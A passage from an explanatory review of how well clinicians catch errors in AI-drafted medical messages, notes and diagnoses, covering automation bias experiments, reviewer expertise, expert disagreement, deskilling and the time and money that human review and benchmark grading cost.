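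The physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look accurate to anyone who simply counted recoveries. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because fewer of the others received the drug. On average, physicians withheld the drug from about three of the "highly sensitive" patients. To discover the error, they had to withhold it from more of that group or compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

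Vinas and colleagues' second experiment, with 118 other physicians, removed this complication. This time the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the "highly sensitive" and "less sensitive" groups recovered equally often whatever the physician did. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. The average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, which was good evidence that the drug was unnecessary.

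In the first experiment, the researchers also asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer significantly predicted how they used the drug. If this holds elsewhere, a hospital could not identify the staff most likely to over-rely on a system by asking how much they trust it.

The experiments do not show that physicians defer to AI in particular, because no group saw the same labels from another source. In earlier experiments by the same team, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to AI, so the effect may apply to any official-looking classification. Participants also reported their own profession on an online recruitment platform. They were not told whether the AI had been validated, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have assumed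 it had been.

The findings are more relevant to risk scores than to drafted text. No single patient could prove the labels wrong, because some patients in each group recover and some do not. If a note lists the wrong medication for a patient, however, a reviewer can find the error by checking one fact. The experiments still weaken the hope that clinicians will learn a tool's faults by using it. These physicians learned the outcome after every patient, which is much better feedback than people who approve drafts usually get.

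### Why the rates differ

Researchers counted different things in these experiments, so the percentages in the table are not all detection rates.

| Reviewers and task | Cases with a wrong output | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians, patient messages | 4 of 18 | Errors corrected before sending | About 33% |
| Junior clinicians, medical information | Not given by Ashoo | Hallucinations detected | 15.8% |
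| 44 trained physicians, diagnosis | 3 of 6 in one group | Correct top diagnosis, all cases | 76.1%, against 90.5% with error-free advice |
| 101 radiologists, diagnosis from images | 4 to 7 of 20 | Wrong diagnoses not followed | 69% to 75% with a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, 20% to 37% with a list |
| 13 family doctors, spoken consultations | Varied | First diagnosis matched the tool's wrong one | 55.8% when shown it, 38.8% when not |

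The experiments in the first two rows are the closest to human review of text. Reviewers did badly in both, and among the diagnostic groups only the radiologists who saw a ranked list did about as badly. One likely reason is that physicians who answered messages received a finished reply and could send it without forming a view of the case, while those in the diagnostic experiments had to write down a diagnosis. In the Pakistani trial they also had to list the findings for and against it, and had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Working out an answer gives a clinician something to compare with the model's. This explanation fits most of the results, but not those for the ranked list. It remains an inference, because none of the experiments had one group approve outputs while another group, given the same outputs, worked out its own answers.

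The reviewers also had different sources to check against. The radiologists had the image on the screen next to the model's diagnosis, while a clinician checking a drug fact in a paragraph of medical information has to remember it or look it up.

But reviewers can miss errors even with the source in view. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw each image with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The ten correct suggestions may explain part of the contrast with Spitzer's radiologists, whose model made mistakes throughout.

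The success rate also depends on how corrections are scored. Radiologists in Spitzer's experiment "overrode" a wrong diagnosis by writing anything else, right or wrong, whereas a physician fixing a wrong reply to a patient has to notice the error and replace it with something right. If Spitzer and colleagues had counted only correct replacements, the success rate would have been lower, perhaps much lower on cases that were difficult for both people and the model.

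Averaging these figures into one detection rate for human review would therefore be a mistake. The best available estimate of how many errors a clinic's doctors will catch in drafted replies is the one third from the simulated inbox. The sample was small, but the participants were practising physicians doing the same task.

### What simulated cases leave out

In every experiment that reported the share of wrong outputs, errors were much more common than serious errors appear to be in practice. Researchers need frequent errors to get a result from a few dozen participants. Wrong drafts made up 22% of the simulated inbox, while 5.3% of notes at Davis had a serious error. Because of the rare-target effect, clinicians could be worse at catching errors in a clinic than in the experiment. To measure detection at a realistic error rate, researchers would need far more drafts. At 5.3%, a physician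 would have to review about 75 drafts to see four serious errors.

The age of the models adds to this uncertainty. It matters less in the experiments with planted errors, because the researchers chose the errors. But Spitzer's results and those from Spain depend on the mistakes that GPT-4 and GPT-4o made. Newer models make fewer errors that a radiologist would recognize at once. The remaining errors could be harder to notice, in which case the older experiments would overstate how well reviewers catch errors now.

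Participants also knew nothing about the patients beyond what the researchers wrote. A family doctor may remember that a patient had a blood clot last year, and can open the chart, call the patient or ask a nurse. Vinas and colleagues note that their participants lacked information clinicians normally have, including the patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease. Real review could therefore be better than review in the simulations, particularly for visit notes and messages from regular patients.

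Clinicians may take more care with real patients than with vignettes, where a mistake can't harm anyone and no medical board will ask them to explain it. Junior clinicians did no better at higher stakes, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility because the stakes were simulated. Ordinary working conditions could make clinicians less careful than they were in the experiments. The family doctors in Spain took part from home and were told to find a quiet place without interruptions, and most doctors don't work through their inbox under those conditions.

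A vignette also ends when the physician sends the message or names the diagnosis. In practice, a pharmacist may then question a misspelled drug, or a worried parent may call back when the child gets worse. More errors therefore pass the reviewer than harm patients, but these experiments cannot measure how many more. Later checks help less with some errors than with others. A child with ketoacidosis can become dangerously ill within a day, so a parent who accepts the advice about a stomach virus may call back too late.

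*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were simply adopting a model's assessments. Some physicians saw patients with help from a chatbot called PreA and others without it. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets of clinical notes apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in how the physicians took histories, examined patients, made diagnoses, ordered tests or planned treatment.

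The researchers call this compelling evidence against physicians directly adopting the chatbot's content. It is evidence against wholesale copying, which one might expect from the vignette experiments. But the notes could also look alike because the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, and a few accepted errors among many ordinary notes would not change the overall pattern. The comparison did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the physicians corrected.

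## What expertise reviewers need

Clinicians missed most of the errors in drafted replies and medical information, so a clinic might look for reviewers with more years in practice, the right specialty, personal knowledge of the patient, or an understanding of how language models fail. Researchers have tested students, trainees and experienced doctors, but seldom on the same task, so it is easy to mistake a difference between tasks for a difference between reviewers.

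### Students and trainees

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (Zhou, Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested 137 general practice trainees from four Chinese hospitals. GPT-4o first answered and explained 386 mock exam questions. Experts found 87 of these outputs faulty, of which 74 gave a wrong answer and 13 gave the right answer with a faulty explanation. The trainees then marked a set of outputs, half of them faulty, as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They took the test in groups so that nobody could look anything up.

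Zhou and colleagues found that the median trainee rejected only 26% of the faulty outputs. Overall accuracy was higher, at 55%, because it also counts the correct outputs that trainees accepted. A trainee who accepted every output would have scored 50%. Trainees were less accurate on clinical cases than on the other subjects, and more than half of GPT-4o's outputs on those cases were faulty.

Medical students in London made the opposite mistake, failing to recognize right answers more often than wrong ones. *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reports how 148 final-year students judged answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to ten clinical questions. Five answers were wrong. Averaged across the questions, 71% of students recognized a wrong answer as wrong, but 57% recognized a right answer as right. These averages are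 rough because the response rate fell from 98% on the first question to 59% on the last.

The London students detected errors at almost three times the rate of the Chinese trainees, but much of that gap comes from how willing each group was to reject an answer. The trainees accepted about 80% of all the answers they saw, and the students accepted about 43%. Counting right and wrong answers together, the students judged about 64% correctly, only nine percentage points more than the trainees. Because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, a detection rate means little without the share of correct outputs that the reviewer also rejects.

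In a randomized trial by Teng and colleagues, students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no explanations, another had correct AI explanations, and a third had misleading ones that often used accurate premises to support a wrong conclusion. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026), which draws on an early, unedited version of the article, reports scores of 21% with no explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones.

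A score of 21% is about what guessing would produce if the questions had five options, as licensing questions often do. These students knew too little to check the explanations. In the group given misleading explanations, 70% of the wrong answers were the option the explanation supported, compared with 25% in the group given none. But students can't simply have deferred to whatever they read, because the group given correct explanations would then have scored far above 23%.

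Both kinds of explanation raised the students' confidence, from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a supervisor couldn't have used their confidence to decide which answers to check.

The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares this trial with a more encouraging study by Xin and colleagues, which followed 372 senior students who used AI tools under supervision for 12 months. Students who used the tools more later reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain the different results. It might, but Xin's study relied on students' ratings of themselves, whereas Teng's tested whether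 their answers were correct.

### Experience and specialty

Orson Xu's dermatology study offers the best direct comparison of reviewers with different levels of expertise. According to Columbia DBMI, primary care physicians' diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same when the tool gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students doing the same task deferred to bad advice noticeably more often. Laypeople did worse still, but they had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had to list possible diagnoses for a skin disease (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

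Zewe also reports that the people who deferred most to the tool did worst without it. Skill at the particular task may therefore do more than seniority to keep reviewers from deferring too much.

Experience made less difference in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which compared radiographers with students. The radiographers were more accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The researchers grouped all radiographers together regardless of their experience, which could have hidden an effect.

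There is less evidence on reviewers' specialty. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2021 pilot study by Micocci and colleagues in which most general practitioners failed to reject a wrong AI diagnosis of a skin lesion. Those who knew some dermatology did better.

Expertise doesn't help with an error that the reviewer never stops to consider. The physicians who missed two thirds of the errors in the simulated inbox were working in their own field, and catching a typo in a drug's name takes attention more than knowledge. Xu's team also found that physicians deferred more when they saw the tool's suggestion before forming their own view. A clinician who opens a drafted reply usually hasn't formed a view yet, so experts may be less resistant to errors in drafts than they were in the dermatology study as a whole.

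### Knowing the patient

No experiment described here measured whether reviewers catch more errors when they know the patient. Reviewers who know the patient almost certainly catch some errors that a stranger would miss. A stranger would have had no reason to doubt the Davis note that attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. But knowing the patient could also make omissions harder to notice. A doctor who remembers that the patient has lost weight may not notice that the note leaves it out, and the next doctor to read the note will not have that memory.

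Miura and colleagues propose that advanced practice nurses review draft patient messages and visit notes first, because these nurses often manage chronic illness and know what a patient wants and can cope with at home. The nurse would check each draft against the chart, adapt the wording to the patient and add warning signs to watch for. Anything that implied a new diagnosis or treatment would go to a physician. This is a sensible way to use nurses' knowledge of patients and physicians' knowledge of medicine, but Miura and colleagues have not yet tested it.

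### How trainees say they check answers

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainees in German general practice between March and June 2026 for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, most often ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service.

| How trainees checked an answer | Trainees who mentioned it (of 17) |
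|---|---|
| Compared it with guidelines or standard references | 12 |
| Judged it by their own medical knowledge | 9 |
| Opened the sources that the AI cited | 6 |
| Questioned the AI further | 6 |
| Discarded the answer if a contradiction persisted | 4 |

A standard reference is the best of these checks for a doctor who doesn't know the subject, because it doesn't depend on the model. Opening the cited sources covers at most the first two of Ashoo's three checks. Doctors can also check an answer against their own knowledge, but one trainee said that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". Their own knowledge helps least when they use AI for ideas they might not have had themselves, such as further possible diagnoses, as 14 of the 17 did.

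Nine trainees used AI to confirm a view they had already formed. One explained that a doctor in a practice, unlike one in a hospital, has no senior physician at hand. Judging by Xu's results, forming a view first should offer some protection. But nine trainees also described a false sense of security, and one noted that a leading question can make the AI confirm what the doctor already thinks.

The interviews show what trainees know they should do, but the counts don't measure how often they did it when many patients were waiting. Dreher and colleagues contacted 48 trainees to recruit these 17, so people interested in AI may be over-represented.

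### When experts disagree

So far, "wrong" has meant what the researchers or their experts judged to be wrong, but experts often disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental distress. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

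OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of language models built from 5,000 health conversations, supports the same conclusion. OpenAI had both GPT-4.1 and physicians judge whether responses met criteria that physicians had agreed on. In five of seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. OpenAI takes this as evidence that its automatic grader works, but it also means that one doctor's verdict poorly predicts other doctors' verdicts, even when they all apply the same written criterion.

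A simple calculation shows what this does to a test that treats one expert's verdict as the truth. Suppose that every response has a right verdict, and that each expert reaches it with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range for mental health, implies that *a* is about 0.85. A single expert would then be wrong about 15% of the time, and a model that was always right would score only 85% against that expert's verdicts. A developer couldn't tell that model from one that made real mistakes in 15% of cases.

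This estimate rests on generous assumptions. Clinicians with similar training may make the same mistakes, and so agree more often than they are right. Some agreement also happens by chance. If two experts each approved 80% of responses at random, they would still agree on 68% of them. Some responses may also have no right verdict, since two competent psychiatrists can reasonably differ over how directly to challenge a delusion.

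### When another reviewer is worth the cost

A second reviewer helps most when the first has overlooked something. In the simulated inbox, five of 20 physicians noticed the child's ketoacidosis. If reviewers were chosen at random from this group, one would have a 25% chance of catching the error. The chance that at least one of two reviewers working separately would catch it is 45%.

Whether a second reviewer is worth paying for depends on how much harm the missed errors could do. In the invented clinic with 10,000 drafts, the first reviewer missed 130 serious errors. A second reviewer with the same 35% detection rate would catch about 45 of them for another $50,000, or roughly $1,100 each, compared with $714 for each error the first reviewer caught. That could be worth paying for medication changes but not for messages about appointments. The cost per error caught would be higher if both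 reviewers tended to miss the same subtle errors, or if each read less carefully because someone else was also checking.

An adjudicator is useful when two reviewers have both considered a point and disagree. Asgari's team used a senior clinician for this, and Zhou and colleagues used a third expert who cast the deciding vote. If experts are right 85% of the time and disagree on 26% of responses, calling in a third only for disagreements takes an average of 2.26 reviews per response. This would raise accuracy to about 94%, but only if the experts' mistakes are independent.

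Adjudication by a third expert is easiest to justify in grading, because developers may reuse the same verdicts every time they test a new model, and a wrong verdict would distort each of those tests. When reviewers are approving drafts, each verdict affects only one draft, so a third opinion makes sense only where a mistake could do serious harm. If experts still disagree after discussing a case, developers learn more from a record of the disagreement than from the majority verdict alone.

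### Loss of skill

The best-known medical evidence for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors were all experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

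The study, published in the *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, was observational, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Many people still took it as proof that AI erodes doctors' skills. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and tired doctors may find fewer adenomas. Doctors who used the software in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier rate. A loss of unaided skill wouldn't by itself explain that, but a heavier workload or a change in patients could.

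Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but looked less carefully on days without the software. That would be no better for patients, but a clinic could probably reverse it more easily.

The evidence on people who review text is still limited to worries. Eleven of the 17 trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed feared losing the ability to think independently or critically, and eight expected to remember fewer medical facts. Ong and colleagues note that the next generation could face "never skilling", where trainees don't acquire a skill at all. They add that similar fears about calculators in schools proved unfounded, though AI now also affects judgement and communication. If never skilling does happen, future reviewers will detect fewer errors than today's doctors, who learned their work without a model.

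### What to look for and what to teach

Subject knowledge is the best-supported requirement for reviewers. In Waldock and colleagues' study, 62% of the sound reasons students gave for their verdicts included a specific pathology test. The students most valued their pathology and case-based teaching. This is their own opinion of what helped, but it fits the dermatology results. Some evidence also supports teaching reviewers to form a view before they read the output, and a clinic could build this step into its software.

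The case for teaching people how models fail is weaker. Physicians in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors despite their training in AI. In Zhou and colleagues' study, trainees who frequently used AI applied stricter standards to it, but strict reviewers also reject more correct text, so this doesn't show that they were better at finding errors. A general warning seems to do little, as *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026) reports from a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students.

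Short courses change how people feel about AI output. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for hospital residents. After it, the share who felt confident in appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share who worried about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each person's answers from before and after. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of success, since Teng's students became more confident even when the explanations misled them.

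Eleven of the German trainees thought doctors should learn to write good prompts, and eight wanted them to understand the technology. Both may improve a model's output, but there is no evidence here that either helps reviewers catch its mistakes. The trainees also asked for their courses to include examples of AI errors, which seems more promising. Most of them had already seen hallucinations, typically invented references, so the examples would need to include less obvious errors.

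*Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) recommends teaching students to verify an output claim by claim. Reviewers have to do something similar. Checking each claim could keep them from accepting a whole paragraph because it reads well, but it would not reveal omissions.

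## Records of the time and money that review takes

A clinic can estimate the cost of review from the time its staff spend on it. Electronic record systems log when a clinician opens a message, how long a note stays open and when a reply goes out. These logs come from real work, unlike the experiments on error detection, but they don't show whether the clinician was checking a fact, changing the wording or answering the phone.

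### Drafted replies to patients

Researchers at New York University (NYU) analysed more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024, when clinicians could start a reply from an AI draft or a blank page. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, clinicians who used a draft replied about 20 seconds faster. If those 20 seconds are the 7% in the title, a reply without a draft took a little under five minutes. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, and if they did so mainly for simple questions, some of those replies would have been quick anyway.

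The draft appears on the screen even when the clinician does not intend to use it. The NYU researchers could not be certain whether clinicians read these unused drafts, but estimated that reading one increases the time spent on a message by 135%, compared with reading only what the patient wrote. A message that takes 20 seconds to read would then take 47, and the extra 27 seconds is more than a used draft saves.

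Use of the drafts rose from 12% at the start of the study to about 20%. TechTarget gives these figures as shares of providers, but if clinicians used a fifth of all drafts, they would save 20 seconds on each of 20 replies per 100 messages, or just under seven minutes in total. They would lose all of that time if they spent more than five seconds on each of the 80 unused drafts. Reading all 80 in full, at 27 seconds each, would take 36 minutes.

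The NYU researchers suggest producing drafts only for the kinds of messages for which clinicians are likely to use them. They also observed that drafts allowed support staff to handle more messages. This could save a clinic more money than faster replies do, because a physician's time costs more than a support worker's. But the person checking the draft would then have less medical training.

A Dartmouth-led team studied more than 146,000 primary care conversations and presented its results at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Patient Care reports that drafts may not consistently reduce clinicians' work and could sometimes add editing. Sarah Preum, a senior researcher on the team, said that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". If so, clinicians have to supply the medical judgement that a draft lacks, which takes longer than adjusting its tone.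 Patient Care's notice gives no editing times, so any extra work cannot be compared with NYU's 20 seconds.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, most of them simulations. In three of the studies that used live record systems, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. The 17.5% comes from a deployment by Afshar and colleagues, where use later reached 35.8%. By then 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians, so the increase may reflect the new users rather than better drafts. An earlier revision of the model's instructions had reduced complaints but not increased use.

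Clinicians in Afshar's deployment used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In the simulated inbox described earlier, 35% to 45% of physicians sent each wrong draft unedited. The difference may be partly because clinicians at work can ignore a poor draft and write the reply from scratch. The simulation may therefore overstate how often wrong drafts reach patients. Ignored drafts harm nobody, but they waste any time clinicians spend reading them.

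Two of the live studies also measured time. Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies and found that physicians with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent significantly longer messages. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, although their clinicians reported a lighter workload. So the best result for drafted replies is a saving of 20 seconds, and other deployments saved no time. Clinics therefore have little evidence for budgeting as if drafts will save enough time to cover the cost of reviewing them.

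### Editing notes and reports

Ambient scribes are widely used, but researchers have seldom measured how long clinicians take to correct the notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of software that turns speech into clinical documents. It reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At $150 an hour, editing a note costs $11.25, more than twice the $5 that the invented clinic paid for each review. At 4.5 minutes a note, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing.

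Without the scribe, the doctor would have had to write the notes, so those 90 minutes are not all extra work. To know whether the scribe saves time, a clinic has to compare them with the time its doctors take to write the same notes themselves. Small delays also add to the total. In one comparison of products, clinicians needed four to seven steps to sign in and start recording, and with most products they had to copy the finished text into the patient's record.

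Most studies that compared the same clinicians before and after they got a scribe found that they spent less time on notes, but few of these studies had a control group. One controlled trial compared two commercial scribes with usual care and found modest changes, and only one of the products did better than usual care. O'Kane and colleagues also note that several studies with shorter writing times found longer notes. Part of the time saved may therefore become reading time for the next doctor, which the writer's log would not include.

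Editing can be worth the time. O'Kane and colleagues cite a result that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But physicians in the simulated inbox corrected only about a third of the errors they saw. Reviewers of notes from a language model may not do nearly as well as reviewers of speech recognition, because speech recognition often produces a wrong word, and a word that makes no sense is easier to notice than a fluent but false sentence.

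Yesil (2026) argues in *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* that clinicians in radiology spend the time AI saves them on correcting its mistakes. The article, a blog post by the founder of a health AI company, summarizes a systematic review of 101 studies of language models in medical imaging. In one of them, AI assistance cut the time to read a brain MRI scan from 61 to 53 seconds. But when the model drafted the impression, the part of the report that states the radiologist's conclusions, radiologists spent longer editing and changed more text.

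Yesil concludes that the rewriting took more effort than the drafts saved, but does not report how much longer the editing took. Eight extra seconds of editing per scan would have been enough to cancel the gain in reading time, so the conclusion may well be right for that study. The study is weak evidence about radiology in general, since the systematic review rated none of the 101 studies as having a low risk of bias.

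Other radiologists saved a good deal of time. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes 52,230 CT scans from a hospital workflow that let radiologists edit a generated draft report. Huang and colleagues estimated that this saved 5.7 minutes per report compared with the same radiologists' earlier work. In a smaller experiment, five radiologists read chest X-rays 42% faster on average when they had a generated preliminary report, according to MedImaging's *Generative AI model significantly reduces chest X-ray reading time*.

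The CT estimate has the same weakness as NYU's, because radiologists decided when to use the drafts. Still, 5.7 minutes is far more than 20 seconds. A plausible reason is that a radiologist has to examine the scan with or without a draft, so checking the draft adds little work, while a doctor who checks a chart summary has to open the record that the summary was supposed to replace. If this explanation is right, drafts save the most time where the reviewer would have studied the source anyway.

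A shorter reading time counts as a saving only if the reviewer still catches the errors. The clinicians in the invented clinic who skimmed their drafts missed more serious errors, but a time log would have made them look efficient.

### Savings that nobody timed

Some reported savings rest on assumptions about how long the work would have taken without a model. In *Human-Centered AI in Multidisciplinary Medical Discussions* (2025), specialists discussed simulated cases on a chat platform, GPT-4o summarized the discussion, and physicians corrected the summary. To estimate the time saved, the paper calculated writing time from the length of the final report at an assumed 60 characters a minute, so a report of 1,800 characters would count as half an hour of writing. With this method, a wordier model appears to save more time, because every extra sentence adds to the writing that the physician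 supposedly avoided.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, tried to make review faster by redesigning the interface. Their system drafts reports on how well people with chronic diseases are keeping to their treatment. It shows each passage next to a chart of the data behind it, and the physician can check, edit and approve everything on one page. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports, changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found no critical safety problems.

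On average, the physicians did not think they saved time. Zhang and colleagues state that writing such a report by hand typically takes 15 minutes or more, but they give no timings for either the writing or the reviews. Instead, physicians rated the time and effort saved on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant the same as writing by hand. The average was 4.79. One physician's average was 4.00, slightly worse than writing by hand, and another's was 5.38, slightly better.

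Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox" and think physicians check everything, however accurate the drafts are, because they remain responsible for the result. This explanation fits the rules of the US medical boards, but the study did not test it. Fourteen of the 24 reports were for patients the system had classed as urgent, and most doctors would read those closely whatever the law said. The physicians may also have needed more than a few cases each to get used to the page.

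### What developers pay experts

Developers who hire experts to grade outputs or write test questions can report what they paid. These figures show what expert judgement can cost, although the work differs from approving a draft in a clinic.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 80 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench to Japanese healthcare. The original criteria might, for example, require a Brazilian ambulance number and so penalize correct advice for someone in Japan. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, and one physician per case accepted, rewrote or deleted them. Two other physicians then checked the result and graded one model's answer against it.

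The physicians received about 860,000 yen in total, or about 11,000 yen per case. The plan allowed an hour of physician time per case, with 30 minutes for the first physician and 15 for each of the other two. The often-quoted total of 80 physician-hours is therefore planned time, not a record of hours worked. Calls to commercial models cost $60.

At an assumed 150 yen to the dollar, the physicians cost about $5,700, or 95 times the $60 spent on model calls. But the physicians were paid to decide what a good answer must contain, while most of the $60 went on generating answers and applying the physicians' criteria to them. The $60 also excludes the cost of running the main automatic grader on the laboratory's own computers.

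Cost per judgement is a better comparison. A second automatic grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made 30,780 judgements for $28.70, about a tenth of a cent each. The physicians made about 2,000 judgements in the 40 hours planned for checking. If half their pay covered those hours, each judgement cost about $1.40, roughly 1,500 times as much. The $1.40 is an upper limit, because the physicians also checked the criteria during those hours.

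The cheap automatic grading depended on expensive judgements by physicians. Two physicians grading the same item agreed 75.6% of the time. After resolving the disagreements, Hisada and colleagues used the physicians' judgements to decide which of nine automatic graders to trust. The same criteria could then be used to test 18 models. A clinic cannot spread its costs this way, because a doctor who has approved one patient's message still has to review the next one in full.

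The review also found real mistakes. At least one reviewer asked for a change to 65 of 1,020 criteria, at a cost of up to about $44 for each criterion flagged. One criterion, inherited from the original HealthBench, would have penalized good advice by taking eight points from any model that told the user what to do while waiting for emergency services. The team could not save money by reviewing only the difficult cases, because GPT-5.5's estimate of how much work a set of criteria needed matched the first physician's in only 33 of 79 cases.

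*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, with 30 criteria each, that 141 physicians wrote and checked. An easy case took about 8 hours to write from scratch and a hard one about 16. Checking by another physician took 2 to 4 hours more, which adds about a quarter to the writing time.

Zheng and colleagues put the total cost at around 1.6 million yuan, though only as an order of magnitude. This is hard to reconcile with the hours. Multiplying the time per case by the number of easy, medium and hard cases gives between 34,600 and 39,600 hours, so the physicians would have earned 40 to 46 yuan an hour. That is about $6 at seven yuan to the dollar, compared with about $72 for the physicians in Japan. Either the estimates are well off, or the payments did not cover the full value of the physicians' time, so the implied 640 yuan per case is not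 a reliable basis for another developer's budget.

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write medical cases and physicians select from them. Each case offers two medically reasonable choices that favour different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes and preventing harm. The model revised its drafts against a list of quality criteria before any physician saw them, but physicians still rejected 60 of the 110 candidates they reviewed. They edited 24 of the remaining 50, changing a median of 42% of the words in the edited case descriptions.

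| Benchmark | Physicians' work | Physician time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues, 80 cases | Revised and checked model drafts, graded one answer per case | 1 hour per case, planned | About 860,000 yen |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2,500 cases | Wrote and checked cases and criteria | 10 to 20 hours per case, estimated | About 1.6 million yuan |
| Chandak and colleagues, 50 cases | Selected and edited cases written by a model | 110 candidates reviewed for 50 cases | Not given |

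The table doesn't establish that model drafts cut the work from 10 or 20 hours to one, because the physicians started from different material. Hisada's physicians started from HealthBench's existing conversations, most of them generated by models, and from criteria that other physicians had already written for OpenAI. Chandak's physicians started from a model's own cases and had to read more than two for each one they kept. A developer estimating the work would need to include the time spent on rejected cases as well as on the final 50.

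### Costs that the records leave out

Reviewers need training before they start. The physicians in the Pakistani diagnosis trial had each taken a 20-hour course on language models. At $150 an hour, that is $3,000 of a clinician's time, which would pay for 600 of the two-minute reviews in the invented clinic. Zheng's largest group of physicians also had training and a trial round first.

People are often slower with a new tool at first. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, concluded that AI for diagnosing lung nodules may lengthen reporting times during an initial period and improve efficiency later. O'Kane and colleagues describe a similar pattern in one study of scribes, where work outside office hours rose before it fell. A short study can therefore make a tool look worse than it will be once staff have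 adapted, while a study that starts after that point misses the extra time they spent at first.

Published totals often leave out second readers and adjudicators. Hisada's planned hour per case did not include the final stage, in which the research team settled every disagreement and every requested change. Zheng's 1.6 million yuan did not cover a separate group of 135 physicians who wrote and scored answers so that the researchers could set a passing threshold. In a clinic, a nurse may check a draft before passing it to a doctor. The review time is then the nurse's plus the doctor's, even if a manager looks only at the doctor's log.

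Review also makes patients wait. A doctor may need only two minutes to approve a reply but not reach it until the evening, and a request for a second opinion puts the message in another queue. The delay hardly matters for a question about an appointment, but for the child with ketoacidosis in the simulated inbox, the harm from waiting a few hours could outweigh many minutes of a doctor's time. Estimates of the burden of review should include any such harm.

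The cost of insurance is harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues point out that malpractice policies often exclude incidents involving AI while covering human errors, and that physicians keep full liability when they use these tools. A clinic may have to buy extra cover, or its doctors may carry the risk themselves. The studies of drafted replies, notes and reports described here don't estimate the cost of either. If doctors without cover check more than they otherwise would, the logs may already include some of that extra time.

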